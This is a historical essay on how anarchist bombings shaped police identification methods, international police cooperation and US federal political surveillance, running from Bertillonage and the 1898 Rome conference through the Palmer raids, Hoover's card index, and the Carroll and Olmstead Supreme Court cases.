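Ravachol's arrest made Bertillon's system of body measurements famous. Police found him through a waiter, Jules Lhérot, who had noticed a scar on a talkative customer's hand and alerted them when the man came back. In the usual account, Bertillon then identified the prisoner by measuring him and matching the figures to a card that police in Saint-Étienne had made for a petty criminal named François Koenigstein. The match tied the Paris bomber to a man wanted for murdering an elderly hermit. A Paris jury spared Ravachol's life over the bombs, but another court sentenced him to death for the hermit's murder.

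Bertillon's *portrait parlé*, or "spoken portrait", was meant to help detectives find people they could not measure, such as a stranger in a railway station. It reduced about a dozen fixed features of the face, including the shape of the ear and forehead, to standard terms and codes, which police could send abroad by telegraph. Jean Viguié, head of the Sûreté, the French detective police, promised that it would work like a "universal eye" and said that learning it took only thirty lessons of two hours each.

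Bertillonage depended on careful clerks. If two of them measured the same finger slightly differently, the card could end up in the wrong group. Fingerprinting needed only ink, and criminals left prints on glass and furniture. Prints were hard to file until Edward Henry, a police chief in British India, and his assistants Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose solved the problem in the 1890s.

They numbered the fingers from one to ten, starting at the right thumb, and looked for whorls, ridges that form circles or spirals. A whorl on either of the first two fingers scored 16, and the scores for the following pairs were 8, 4, 2 and 1. Any other pattern scored nothing. The clerk added up the scores for the even-numbered fingers, then the odd-numbered ones, and added one to each total. Someone whose only whorl was on the right index finger, number two, went into group 17/1. Each set had 32 possible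 totals, which made 1,024 groups.

Scotland Yard adopted the system in 1901, and other forces, including New York's, followed. Jensen reports that the French did not give up Bertillonage until the 1930s.

### Rome, 1898

On 10 September 1898 Luigi Lucheni, an Italian anarchist, killed Empress Elisabeth of Austria in Geneva. The crime involved three countries, and less than three weeks later Italy invited the governments of Europe to a conference.

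The conference met in Rome from 24 November to 21 December. This report uses Deflem's count of 54 delegates from 21 countries, though Liang gives 19 countries. Most delegates were diplomats and officials, but some were policemen.

Their final protocol defined an anarchist act as one that aimed to destroy all social organisation through violence. The signatories agreed to pass laws against the illegitimate possession of explosives, membership of anarchist groups, anarchist propaganda and helping anarchists. They also agreed to try to limit press coverage, to make death the mandatory penalty for assassinating a head of state, and to stop treating attempts on rulers as political offences exempt from extradition. Each country would set up a central office to watch anarchists and exchange information, and its police would use the *portrait parlé*.

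Britain alone refused to sign the protocol. British law already punished murder and bombing, and ministers did not want to ask Parliament to outlaw a set of opinions or weaken the right of asylum. Britain could also extradite bombers without the protocol. In 1894 an English court approved the extradition of Théodule Meunier, accused of bombing the restaurant where Ravachol was caught. *The Rise and Fall of the 'Social Crime' in Legal Theory* (Jensen, 2018) explains that the judges did not consider Meunier a political offender, because such an offender must be trying to impose a government of his own choice and anarchists wanted no government.

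Governments passed few of the laws they had promised. Jensen finds that the conference's definition had little effect on legislation before 1914, partly because governments kept the proceedings secret. But more governments adopted the clause on extraditing assassins.

Sir Howard Vincent, a British delegate who had once run London's detectives, called two private meetings at which police officials agreed to share more information. They left this agreement out of the protocol. Austria put its central office in the Vienna police headquarters and told it to keep files on important anarchists, to write directly to its counterparts abroad rather than through diplomats, and to volunteer information without being asked. Liang quotes instructions to use the telephone and telegraph and to leave out formal greetings.

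The French ambassador thought the protocol worthless. Vincent claimed that the conference had prevented anarchist attacks for a year and a half, but he had organised the police meetings himself, and a quiet period of that length is weak evidence. In July 1900, nineteen months after the conference ended, an anarchist from Paterson, New Jersey, shot King Umberto of Italy.

### St Petersburg, 1904

Umberto's death and the assassination of the American president William McKinley in 1901 led Russia and Germany to try again. According to Jensen, ten states signed a secret protocol in St Petersburg on 14 March 1904: Russia, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Romania, Serbia, Bulgaria, the Ottoman Empire, Denmark, and Sweden and Norway, which he counts separately although they shared a king. Spain and Portugal joined in June, and Switzerland cooperated without signing. (Liang dates the agreement to December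 1903 and says Portugal stayed out.) The protocol set rules for expelling anarchists, called again for central offices, and allowed police in different countries to write to each other about expulsions.

Italy and the United States, whose leaders had just been murdered, refused to sign. Italy feared that other states would send back thousands of Italian anarchists whom it could not legally keep out, and it saw expulsion as a way to evade extradition law. The United States had no national police force to do the work, and its Senate could not ratify a secret treaty in public session. France and Britain also declined to sign, though both offered to help with police matters.

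By early 1914 Switzerland, Sweden, Norway and Portugal were insisting on a return to diplomatic channels. The Central Powers used the protocol longest, until the end of the First World War. Jensen knows of no specific attack that the protocol or the Rome agreement stopped. Even the Okhrana made little use of the protocol, because its foreign headquarters was in France, which had not signed.

### A small threat in the Netherlands

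Anarchists killed nobody in the Netherlands, but the Dutch police gained a good deal from the fear of them. *The Black International Conspiracy as Security Dispositive in the Netherlands, 1880-1900* (De Graaf, 2013) traces this through the justice ministry's archives. Police and newspapers imagined that a worldwide anarchist conspiracy, the "Black International", was behind scattered attacks.

In May 1894 two bombs went off in Liège, Belgium. The men who planted them had taken money from Cyprien Jagolkovsky, an Okhrana agent who called himself "Baron Ungern-Sternberg". His superiors in Paris wanted western governments to believe in an international conspiracy. Jagolkovsky fled to the Netherlands and left a list of supposed accomplices in his hotel room. The list included Willem Vliegen, a socialist printer in Maastricht. Theodore Serraris, the prosecutor in Den Bosch, had Vliegen watched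 and his premises searched. Vliegen said that the baron had planted an incriminating letter on him, and he was probably right.

Serraris used the affair to ask for secret police officers who spoke French and German, and got them. He also wanted press censorship, which the justice minister, Willem van der Kaay, refused. Van der Kaay told the Germans, who were pressing for tougher laws, that he saw no merit in "cultivating martyrs".

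Police chiefs used the same fear to modernise. Willem Voormolen, the commissioner in Rotterdam, campaigned for Bertillonage, and the government adopted it in 1896. The first national detectives followed in 1897. A committee set up in 1898 cited anarchism as a reason to centralise the whole police force, but the government did not do so. By 1904 the Amsterdam detectives had 1,500 photographic records of anarchists and socialists, and the socialist leader Pieter Troelstra complained in parliament that the detectives were sharing these records with the Okhrana.

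The police were already becoming more professional, so De Graaf does not claim that anarchism created the reforms. Her evidence shows that officials used a foreign threat to speed up reforms they already wanted. Because the country had so few violent anarchists, most of the people officials watched were socialists.

### What reduced the violence

Jensen compares countries to ask why anarchist attacks declined in some and continued in others. His clearest contrast is Italy. In the 1890s its governments used military courts and detained anarchists without convicting them, while its detectives were so weak that they never found the men who bombed parliament. The repression made martyrs of some anarchists, and others avenged them in attacks that culminated in the murder of King Umberto.

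After 1900 Giovanni Giolitti, first as interior minister and then as prime minister, allowed unions to organise and strike, which gave angry workers organisations to join. He refused to pass special laws against anarchists, and Italy dropped the military courts and detention without conviction. He also tried to keep anarchists out of the news. When a man shot at the king in 1912, Giolitti would not use the word "anarchist" and kept most newspapers from printing the attacker's picture.

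The Italian government kept watching anarchists, and sent policemen to recruit informers in New York, Buenos Aires, London and other cities with large Italian communities. In 1906 police found three bombs near a railway line on which the king was due to travel. One of the blunders involved an informer whom the officer in London had dismissed. He used police money to buy a revolver, and fired it at the King of Belgium in 1902.

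Spain passed special laws and created anti-anarchist squads, but the attacks continued. Its police tortured prisoners, and its military courts convicted people on evidence that much of Europe did not believe. The authorities in Barcelona paid Joan Rull to find bombs that he was planting himself. In 1909, after an uprising in the city, the government executed Francisco Ferrer, an anarchist educator, and the execution made him famous.

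Jensen concludes that good intelligence and better protection of rulers helped, that brutality made matters worse, and that legal unions and less publicity did most to end the attacks. The French evidence fits, since anarchists there also moved into the unions after 1894. But Italy changed its policing, labour policy and treatment of the press at about the same time, and it was growing faster than Spain. Comparing the two countries makes a strong case against torture and mass arrests, but it cannot show how much each of Giolitti's other measures contributed.

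### The disputed origins of Interpol

In September 1923, police officials from twenty countries met in Vienna and founded the International Criminal Police Commission, which took the name Interpol in 1956. INTERPOL's *How our history started* traces the idea to a congress in Monaco in April 1914 and leaves out the anti-anarchist meetings. De Graaf sees the Rome conference as the organisation's forerunner.

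Jensen thinks the Rome conference mattered because it promoted police cooperation and gave later agreements a starting point, though full multilateral policing began only in the 1920s. Deflem gives less credit to treaties. In his account, police forces were becoming bureaucracies with their own expertise and some independence from their governments, and they cooperated best when they made the arrangements themselves. He argues that the Monaco congress failed because its organisers still thought in terms of international law, while the Commission founded in Vienna succeeded because policemen set it up without waiting for a treaty and confined it to ordinary crime.

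Deflem and Jensen are closer than this suggests. Deflem accepts that political policing prepared the way for later police cooperation, and Jensen borrows Deflem's idea of a police culture that crossed borders. Both think the important part of the Rome conference was what the policemen arranged among themselves. The Commission was based with the Vienna police, whose headquarters had housed Austria's anti-anarchist office, and its founders again wanted direct contact between forces. This shows continuity of place and method, but it does not prove that the Commission inherited the anarchist files.

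### The Commission's files on Roma

The Commission was meant to catch criminals who crossed borders. *The Evolution of International Policing against "Gypsies" in Central Europe* (Kurda, 2024) describes how, within eight years, it was also planning to register people for the way they lived, targeting Roma, Sinti and other travelling people whom officials called "Gypsies".

Central European states had long pushed travelling families back and forth across their frontiers. In 1909 Switzerland proposed national registers of these families, with fingerprints and photographs. The proposal grew out of border policing and was separate from the campaign against anarchists. Switzerland's neighbours refused because the plan would have obliged them to grant citizenship to people they wanted to expel.

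In 1931 the Commission approved the registers but not the citizenship. Its principles required travelling people to register, give fingerprints and carry special identity papers, banned them from travelling in groups and trading in horses, and restricted their political rights. Delegates later called for family trees. The International Central Office for Combatting the Gypsy Nuisance opened in Vienna in 1936, two years before Germany annexed Austria. So the function creep began under ordinary police officials, most of them from states that the Nazis did not control.

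German influence was already growing when the Commission met in Copenhagen in 1935. At that meeting, a Nazi official described Roma as a race with wandering in its blood. According to Kurda, the delegates recommended that other states adopt Germany's practice of detaining people in camps without trial. After annexing Austria in 1938, the Nazis took over the Commission. Reinhard Heydrich, who ran Germany's security police, became its president in 1940, and the headquarters moved to Berlin.

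It is unclear how far the Commission's files contributed to the genocide of Roma. The historian Thomas Huonker believes the Commission played a decisive part. Kurda finds no conclusive evidence that it was involved, but argues that its surveillance network made the genocide easier to carry out. The role of Germany's own police registry is better documented. It held about 30,000 files by 1942 and helped officials pick out people to deport to Auschwitz.

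When the Commission became Interpol in 1956, its new constitution barred it from any activity of a political, military, religious or racial character. That rule would have prevented it from keeping either the Vienna register or a list of anarchists.

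## Bombings and federal political policing in the United States, 1886–1924

The United States refused to sign the St Petersburg protocol of 1904 partly because it had no national police force to carry it out. Less than sixteen years later, federal agents arrested thousands of suspected radicals in one night.

### Haymarket and the McKinley assassination

On 4 May 1886, Chicago police ordered a workers' meeting near Haymarket Square to end, and somebody threw a bomb at the officers. According to American Heritage's *Terrorism Revisited*, the bomb killed one policeman and mortally wounded seven others. Prosecutors never identified the bomber. They charged eight anarchists as accessories, although they had no concrete evidence connecting the men to the attack. They did have plenty of evidence that anarchists admired dynamite. In 1885 a Chicago anarchist paper, *The Alarm*, had printed a letter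 claiming that dynamite "beats a bushel of ballots all hollow".

The court sentenced seven of the eight to death. In November 1887 Illinois hanged four of them, including Albert Parsons, the editor of *The Alarm*. A fifth killed himself in his cell. Six years later a new governor, John Altgeld, reviewed the record and pardoned the three survivors.

Illinois handled the entire Haymarket case, and Congress passed no law against anarchists until after one had killed a president. On 6 September 1901 Leon Czolgosz fatally shot William McKinley with a revolver at an exhibition in Buffalo, New York. Czolgosz was born in the United States to Polish immigrants, but McKinley's successor, Theodore Roosevelt, treated the crime as a foreign problem. In a speech quoted in The History Reader's *Theodore Roosevelt*, he said anarchists "should be kept out of this country". In 1903 Congress barred anarchists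 from immigrating and required the government to deport any it found within three years of their arrival, though neither rule could have applied to Czolgosz.

Newell (2016), in *The Origins of American Counterterrorism*, calls this threat inflation and measures it by counting the groups that officials and newspapers treated as part of the threat. After 1901 these included immigrants, socialists, labour activists and feminists. His measure shows how widely people applied the label, but not whether they were wrong to do so. The law of 1903 is better evidence that the threat was inflated, because Congress responded to Czolgosz's crime by restricting foreigners even though he was a citizen.

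Jensen notes that New York, New Jersey and Wisconsin made it a crime in 1902 and 1903 to advocate "criminal anarchy". In 1920 New York used its law to convict Benjamin Gitlow, a communist who had published a manifesto. McKinley's death also led to the Secret Service, a Treasury agency founded to catch counterfeiters, taking on the job of protecting presidents.

### The founding of the Bureau of Investigation

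In 1908 the Department of Justice acquired its own detectives. Until then it had borrowed them from the Secret Service, using 60 in 1906 and 65 the next year, according to Fox's *The Birth of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*. James Tawney, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, complained that these loans gave every department a secret service that Congress had never authorised. Congressmen also argued over an investigation in which Secret Service men followed a naval midshipman who had run away with a married woman. In May 1908 Congress banned the loans, effective 1 July.

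The Attorney General, Charles Bonaparte, had already asked Congress for a permanent force. He now created one without its permission, combining the department's investigators with nine men from the Secret Service. On 26 July 1908 he told his lawyers to send most investigations to the new force's chief. That December Roosevelt claimed that congressmen had banned loans of Secret Service agents because they didn't want to be investigated, and the House rebuked him by 212 votes to 36. Nobody in that debate criticised Bonaparte's detectives. The next Attorney General named them the Bureau of Investigation in March 1909, and within two years Congress had tripled their number.

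Fox describes a fight between Congress and a president who thought he could do anything the law did not forbid, and anarchism plays no part in his account. In *Federal Bureau of Investigation*, an anniversary volume, he adds that a couple of the cases behind the quarrel concerned land fraud in the West. The FBI's *History* lists the Bureau's early work as banking, bankruptcy, naturalisation, antitrust, land fraud and peonage, a form of forced labour. Fox was the FBI's historian and wanted to rebut writers who saw the Bureau as a secret police from the start, but the debates he cites are public and the list of early cases is consistent with his account.

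Schmidt (2000), in *Red Scare*, offers a broader explanation that also doesn't depend on bombings. The federal government needed investigators because it was taking on more of the economy and making more conduct a federal crime. Newell sees fear of political violence as central to the creation and growth of the federal security agencies, including the Bureau. That fits the immigration law and the Secret Service's new duties much better than the events of 1908. The Bureau became important to the history of anarchism later, when the Justice Department used detectives hired for other reasons to enforce the law that Congress had passed after McKinley's death.

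### New York's identification bureau and bomb squad

New York's police pioneered identification methods in the United States. Steven Johnson told 99% Invisible that the department remade itself between 1900 and 1920. Joseph Faurot built up a small identification bureau despite his colleagues' resistance, and Arthur Woods, who became commissioner in 1914, backed the new methods.

In Faurot's most famous case, in 1911, Charles Crispi was accused of stealing underwear from a loft in SoHo. The burglar had left a fingerprint that matched one already in the police files, and the prosecution had almost no other evidence. When Faurot's explanation baffled the jury, the prosecutors proposed a test. Faurot left the room, and one juror pressed a finger against a pane of glass. All the jurors then gave inked prints. Faurot came back, compared them with the mark on the glass and identified the right man.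 Crispi changed his plea to guilty.

An English court had convicted a burglar on fingerprint evidence in 1902, and a Chicago jury had relied partly on fingerprints to convict a murderer in 1910, so Johnson is wrong to say that nobody had previously been convicted on such evidence. The courtroom test was easier than detective work because Faurot had only twelve people to choose from and knew that one of them had touched the glass. It showed that he could match a print, but not how often an examiner would make a mistake when searching thousands of cards.

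In 1914 New York's police commissioner, Arthur Woods, set up a bomb squad, which put an undercover detective among the city's Italian anarchists. The next March police arrested two of them over a plot to bomb St Patrick's Cathedral. The defence claimed that the detective had instigated the plot, raising the same question as the Walsall case in England, but the jury convicted both men. Detectives had been joining plots since the Fenian campaign, although Publishers Weekly (2024), in its review of *The Infernal Machine*, lists undercover work among the police's "new techniques".

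Johnson reports that from about 1896 to the early 1920s Owen Eagan, the city fire department's explosives expert, defused or examined the wreckage of more than 7,000 bombs, well over 200 a year. In the same interview Johnson says that 7,000 bombs had "gone off", which cannot be right if Eagan defused some of them.

They were not all political either. Criminals used small bombs to extort money from shopkeepers, setting one off outside a shop whose owner would not pay, so New York had good reason to have a bomb squad even without anarchists. Johnson says that some of the 7,000 were of this kind and that "a number" were political, but gives no breakdown. The political share was probably small, since by Jensen's count anarchists killed few people outside Russia, though deaths are an imperfect measure because many bombs killed nobody.

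### The wartime Bureau

The Bureau began watching people for their politics during the First World War. In 1916 Congress changed a clause in the Justice Department's budget to let agents investigate matters for the State Department, even without a crime, if the Attorney General told them to. By the end of March 1917, just before the United States entered the war, the Bureau had sorted suspect foreigners into classes. It wanted to arrest 98 as soon as war began and to make another 140 post bonds. That October, Congress required licences for explosives.

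The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), from a Senate investigation into the intelligence agencies, describes how the Bureau of Investigation enlisted a volunteer group, the American Protective League, as an auxiliary. In 1918, 35 agents, 2,000 of these volunteers, 2,350 servicemen and several hundred police rounded up about 50,000 men in New York and New Jersey, without proper warrants, to find those avoiding military service. The army inducted about 1,500 of the men. Federal prosecutors also brought nearly 2,000 cases over disloyal remarks.

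Hoover, then in his early twenties, spent the war at the Justice Department, working on the registration of German nationals. He had worked at the Library of Congress as a student. By the end of the war in November 1918, the department had agents, informers and files on critics of the government, and Hoover knew how to organise them.

### The bombs of 1919

Events in 1919 frightened conservatives. The Bolsheviks held Russia, American communists were forming parties, and a general strike shut down Seattle for five days. At the end of April, bombs began to arrive by post in wrapping from Gimbels department store. The first, in Seattle, failed because somebody opened it upside down. The second exploded at the Georgia home of Thomas Hardwick, a former senator, injuring his wife and blowing off a servant's hands.

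A New York postal clerk read about the wrapping on his way home and remembered 16 identical parcels that he had set aside because of a problem with the postage. He went back and raised the alarm, and Eagan defused one of the bombs. The addressees included the financier J. P. Morgan, the Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes and the Attorney General, A. Mitchell Palmer. As with Ravachol's waiter and the Birmingham chemical supplier, the crucial information came from an observant member of the public rather than a detective.

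On the night of 2 June, bombs exploded at the homes of officials in several cities. The man carrying one to Palmer's house in Washington blew himself up on the way to the door. Historians generally attribute both sets of bombs to followers of Luigi Galleani, an Italian anarchist whom the government was about to deport. Leaflets left at the scenes complained of deportations, which fits Jensen's finding that heavy-handed repression made anarchist violence worse. No one was ever convicted of either set of attacks.

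Palmer responded in August by creating a Radical Division, soon known as the General Intelligence Division, with Hoover at its head. It had no criminal law to enforce, because the wartime provisions on disloyalty had lapsed and Congress did not replace them. But Congress had recently strengthened the immigration law of 1903, removing the three-year limit in 1917 and then making membership of a revolutionary organisation enough for deportation. William Flynn, the Bureau's director, therefore told his agents to concentrate on foreigners, but also to collect evidence against citizens in case Congress later passed a law that would allow prosecutors to use it.

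### Hoover's card index

The Bureau already had plenty of information but had trouble finding it. In BackStory's *Segment from Keeping Tabs*, a historian describes people searching stacks of wartime reports for hours to find one about a particular person. Hoover's solution was a card index, which his staff modelled on the Library of Congress card catalogue and its numbered classes, according to Tropics of Meta's *When Hoover Met Palmer* (2023). A card recorded a person's name, city, state, organisation and ideology.

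Hoover's card index had separate cards for people, organisations, publications and places. He wrote in a 1920 report that an official who looked up a city could see "in a few moments" which radical groups existed there, who belonged to them and who their officers were.

Police in Paris had used Bertillon's cards to identify prisoners. Hoover's cards recorded a person's associates and beliefs, and a clerk could make one for someone who had never been arrested or accused of anything.

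Hoover put the index at more than 150,000 cards in 1920. OutHistory's *FBI and Homosexuality*, citing a biography of Hoover, gives a total of 450,000 by autumn 1921. That total included cards for groups, newspapers and towns, and one person could appear on several cards, so it is not a count of radicals, though some writers report it as one.

The index covered far more people than the bombers. In November 1920 Hoover asked for estimates of various organisations' strength. Scully (1920) replied from the New York office, guessing that the country had 1,000 Italian and 500 Russian anarchists. His list also included the Socialist Party, with 150,000 members, and the Universal Negro Improvement Association, Marcus Garvey's movement for black self-reliance. He agreed with Hoover that exact figures were impossible.

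### The Palmer raids

Hoover first used the system against Emma Goldman, the country's best-known anarchist, and Alexander Berkman, who had tried to kill the steel executive Henry Clay Frick in 1892. He assembled a book-length file of Goldman's speeches for her deportation hearing, which took organisation but not much detection because she had given them in public. On 21 December 1919 the government shipped Goldman, Berkman and 247 others to Russia. Goldman had lived in the United States for more than thirty years and claimed citizenship through a former husband, but the government had cancelled his naturalisation.

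On the night of 2 January 1920, agents of the Bureau and the Immigration Bureau carried out the main raids in 33 cities to arrest members of two new communist parties. The Church Committee puts the arrests at "some ten thousand", many of them citizens or people who belonged to neither party. American Heritage reports that more than 4,000 people were rounded up. Estimates differ partly because agents arrested many people without warrants and soon released them.

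Officials had planned the interrogations to get prisoners to incriminate themselves. The government needed this because Flynn wanted to protect his informers and would not let them testify. Defence lawyers had been advising immigrants to stay silent, and three days before the raids officials changed the immigration rules so that hearings could begin without a lawyer. Hoover later argued against granting bail, because it let prisoners consult their lawyers and so "defeats the ends of justice". He also wanted to hold people against whom there was no proof, in case evidence turned up elsewhere.

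The government eventually deported 556 of those arrested, according to the figure usually given. It released most of the others without apology or redress.

### Officials, lawyers and a judge resist

The Justice Department could make arrests, but only the Labor Department could order a deportation. The Secretary of Labor restored the right to a lawyer and to bail. In March 1920 his assistant secretary, Louis Post, took charge of the cases and began reading the files himself. Some prisoners had been Socialist Party members whose branches had transferred them to the Communist Party without telling them. Post refused to deport people for that, or on the basis of illegally seized membership lists or confessions made without a lawyer. He cancelled well over a thousand warrants, and some accounts say more than 2,000. Members of Congress threatened to impeach him, but he defended his decisions at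 a hearing and kept his job.

In the National Popular Government League's report *To the American People* (1920), published in May, twelve prominent lawyers, including Roscoe Pound, the dean of Harvard Law School, accused the Justice Department of continually violating the Constitution and the law. They described illegal searches, brutal interrogations and informers who had risen to influential positions in radical groups and, on instructions from Washington, called meetings so that agents could arrest everyone who came. Hoover then had the files searched for evidence that his critics were radicals themselves. Within months, function creep had extended surveillance from suspected revolutionaries to people who objected to how he treated them.

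George Anderson, a federal judge in Boston, heard much of the same evidence in *Colyer v. Skeffington*, a case brought by immigrants held after the raids. In June 1920 he condemned the arrests as lawless and ordered the immigrants' release. He also ruled that immigrants could not be deported for belonging to the Communist Party, because the government had not proved that the party advocated violence. An appeal court reversed that part of the decision in 1922.

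Without Post, the index and the raids might have led to thousands of deportations. He insisted on seeing evidence, and he could stop deportations without a new law or a court order because he had authority over a step the Bureau could not avoid.

### The Wall Street bombing

On 16 September 1920 a bomb in a horse-drawn wagon exploded outside J. P. Morgan's bank on Wall Street, killing 38 people and injuring hundreds. It was far deadlier than the bombs of 1919. Investigators suspected Galleani's followers but never solved the case.

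The attack came eight months after the raids, when Hoover's index already held well over 100,000 cards. In his report on the division's work that year, Hoover said the division had wrecked the communist parties and quietened the radical press. The Church Committee found little in the report about preventing violence or catching anyone who had committed it. Hoover did not claim to have identified the bombers whose attacks had led to the division's creation. The deportations could have removed someone who would have planted a bomb. But the index was designed to find members of organisations, and a small group of bombers who kept no membership list could escape it.

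### Stone's limits and what survived them

The Bureau kept watching radicals under its next director, William Burns, who had run a private detective agency. It reported to Congress on communists in schools, athletic clubs and women's groups, and supplied evidence for prosecutions under state laws. In April 1924, after a series of scandals in the Justice Department, President Calvin Coolidge appointed Harlan Fiske Stone as Attorney General. Stone had protested against the Palmer raids and asked the Senate to investigate them.

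In 1924, Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone made William J. Burns resign as director of the Bureau of Investigation and restricted the Bureau to investigating conduct that federal law forbade. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* quotes his rule that the Bureau was "not concerned with political or other opinions of individuals".

Stone chose Hoover to carry this out because Hoover had a reputation for honesty and efficiency. Roger Baldwin of the American Civil Liberties Union was sceptical, so Hoover met him and said that he had played an "unwilling part" in the earlier abuses. Baldwin believed him and told Stone that the union had misjudged Hoover. But Hoover's 1920 letters about bail and holding prisoners without proof suggest that he took part willingly.

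Stone's order ended the Bureau's own investigations of radicals for about a decade. It left a good deal in place:

- the wartime and postwar files, which Stone believed he could not destroy without an Act of Congress
- the budget clause of 1916, under which a later Attorney General could again order investigations that did not concern a crime
- a steady supply of information about communists, which agents no longer sought but still forwarded to headquarters when people volunteered it
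- the state sedition laws, the army's intelligence officers and the private detectives whom companies paid to spy on unions.

By Schmidt's figures, the Bureau had 34 employees in 1909, 1,127 in 1920 and 643 in 1929. It shrank by more than two-fifths from its peak but stayed far larger than at its founding. Political policing explains only part of this growth, because by 1924 the Bureau was responsible for 60 classes of crime, including interstate car theft.

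Also in 1924, Congress paid to combine two large fingerprint collections at the Bureau, one from the federal prison at Leavenworth and the other from the police chiefs' association. The Bureau therefore became better able to identify people in the same year that Stone reduced its political surveillance. The two changes were independent, because Stone objected to agents investigating people's opinions, and a fingerprint file could help them find a car thief without recording his politics.

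### Johnson's thesis

Johnson sees these events as a conflict between dynamite, which gave a few anarchists the power to frighten governments, and the fingerprints, files and indexes that governments used in response. New York's methods then became the basis for federal ones. Johnson finds it a "tragic irony" that people who wanted to destroy the state helped create one that watched nearly everybody (quoted in the New York Journal of Books review of *The Infernal Machine*, 2024).

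The events of 1919 support him best. Palmer set up the Radical Division two months after a bomber reached his house. The historian Beverly Gage also treats this period as a turning point, writing that Hoover launched "an unprecedented experiment in peacetime political surveillance" (quoted by Tropics of Meta). Newell notes that Gage has also warned against treating political violence as something outside the American experience. In her view, the bombs belonged to a long history of American political conflict, and officials were not simply imagining a danger. But she attributes the change to what Hoover did with his position, which makes it seem less like the inevitable result of a clash between technologies.

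In his review of Johnson's book, the critic Alex Good doubts that the decline of anarchism and the rise of scientific policing depended on each other. He thinks anarchism would have declined anyway with the First World War, as many socialist movements did, and that scientific policing would still have developed because the technology was improving and the police had organised crime to deal with. The New York evidence supports his view, since Faurot proved the value of fingerprints in the case of a man who stole underwear.

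Schmidt argues that businessmen and officials wanted the federal government to take over the surveillance of unions and radicals from private detectives. By his figures, the Bureau's budget rose from $485,000 in 1916 to $2,350,000 in 1919. Most of that increase came with the war, so bombings cannot explain it. His account also helps explain why agents watched strikers and black organisations that had nothing to do with bombs. It explains less well why Palmer, who was under pressure from the Senate and the press as well as from business, acted when he did.

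One problem is that Johnson uses "information science" for two different things. Faurot's files helped to show who had committed a known crime, while Hoover's index recorded what people believed. A country could have kept files to solve crimes without indexing people's beliefs, as the Bureau largely did for about a decade after 1924.

In the United States, much as in the Netherlands, dynamite therefore sped up changes that officials already wanted. American police would almost certainly have collected fingerprints without it, and the Justice Department already had detectives, informers and wartime files. But it is harder to imagine Palmer creating a Radical Division that August if nobody had bombed his house.

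## Telephones, cars and the FBI, 1919–1978

In October 1919, two months after Palmer created the Radical Division, Congress gave the Bureau of Investigation responsibility for interstate car theft. The National Motor Vehicle Theft Act made it a federal crime to take a stolen vehicle across a state line, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. Americans had registered fewer than half a million motor vehicles in 1910 and more than nine million by 1920. A thief could now leave a state before its police had a description of the car, and those police had no authority in the next state.

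This law was not a response to a bombing or a panic. When the Supreme Court upheld it in *Brooks v. United States* (1925), Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that the speed of cars had encouraged crime by making escape easy. Enforcing the law also suited Hoover. Car thefts were fairly easy to solve and usually ended in convictions, according to American Heritage's *The Most Dangerous Institution* (2025), a history of the Bureau.

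### Searching a car without a warrant

A week before *Brooks*, the Court had decided in *Carroll v. United States* when officers could search a car. In September 1921 federal Prohibition agents in Grand Rapids, Michigan, posed as customers and arranged to buy whisky from George Carroll and John Kiro, who never delivered it. That December the agents happened to meet the two men driving from the direction of Detroit, where smugglers brought in liquor from Canada. Without a warrant, they stopped the car, tore open a seat and found 68 bottles of whisky and gin.

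The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and officers normally needed a judge's warrant to search a house. Taft reasoned that a driver could take a car out of the area while an officer looked for a judge. An officer could therefore search a car without a warrant if he had probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe it contained something illegal. Taft added that agents could not stop every car in the hope of finding alcohol. Justice James McReynolds dissented because he thought a failed sale eleven weeks earlier and a drive along a public road gave the agents no more than a suspicion.

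The Court based *Carroll* on the risk that the car would be driven away, but it later relaxed that condition. In *Chambers v. Maroney* (1970), it allowed police to search a car without a warrant after they had arrested the occupants and taken the car to the police station.

### The crime laws of 1934

Bank robbers used the same roads as bootleggers. According to American Heritage, public alarm grew after the kidnapping and murder of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby son in 1932. The next year, gunmen in Kansas City ambushed Bureau agents escorting a prisoner, killing the prisoner, an agent and three others. At the time, agents had no authority to make arrests or carry guns.

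In March 1934 the bank robber John Dillinger escaped from jail in Crown Point, Indiana, and drove the sheriff's car to Chicago. Bank robbery was not yet a federal crime, but taking a stolen car across state lines had been one since 1919, so the Bureau joined the hunt.

That May and June, Congress passed laws that Attorney General Homer Cummings had asked for. They made it a federal crime to rob a national bank, to cross a state line to escape prosecution for a serious offence, or to kill a federal agent. They also gave Bureau agents the power to make arrests and carry guns. Another Act taxed machine guns and sawn-off shotguns and required their owners to register them. In July, agents shot and killed Dillinger outside a Chicago cinema.

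American Heritage doubts that there was a national crime wave. The sketchy statistics of the period show no rise in the crime rate after the First World War, and newspapers and officials heavily publicized a handful of cases. The Bureau had fewer than 400 agents, too few to police the whole country. But a robber with a fast car could drive out of a county sheriff's jurisdiction. The new powers long outlasted Dillinger and caused little controversy, partly because an agent who arrests a bank robber has to justify the arrest in court.

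### Olmstead and the telephone

Prohibition also produced the leading case on wiretapping. Roy Olmstead, a former Seattle police lieutenant, smuggled liquor from British Columbia with two seagoing ships, at least 50 workers and an office where staff took orders on three telephone lines. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), his sales came to $176,000 in a bad month.

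Over nearly five months, at least six federal agents listened in on eight telephones and filled 775 typed pages with notes. They tapped the lines in the basement of the office building and in the streets near the suspects' houses, so they did not trespass on anyone's property. They had no warrant, and wiretapping was a crime in Washington State.

Taft wrote for the majority in a five-to-four decision. The Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects", and in his view agents who only listened had not searched a place or seized an object. He reasoned that someone who installs a telephone intends to project his voice to people outside the house. Sealed letters were different because the government ran the post and forbade anyone else to carry them. Congress could protect telephone calls by passing a law.

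In *Olmstead*, Taft quoted his own opinion in *Carroll*, which had told judges to interpret the Fourth Amendment by what people considered unreasonable when it was adopted. But he had adjusted the rules in *Carroll* because cars made warrants inconvenient, and he refused to adjust them in *Olmstead* when telephones made eavesdropping easy. He would have defended the difference by pointing out that the first Congress had let customs officers search ships without a warrant, which gave him a precedent for cars but none for telephones.

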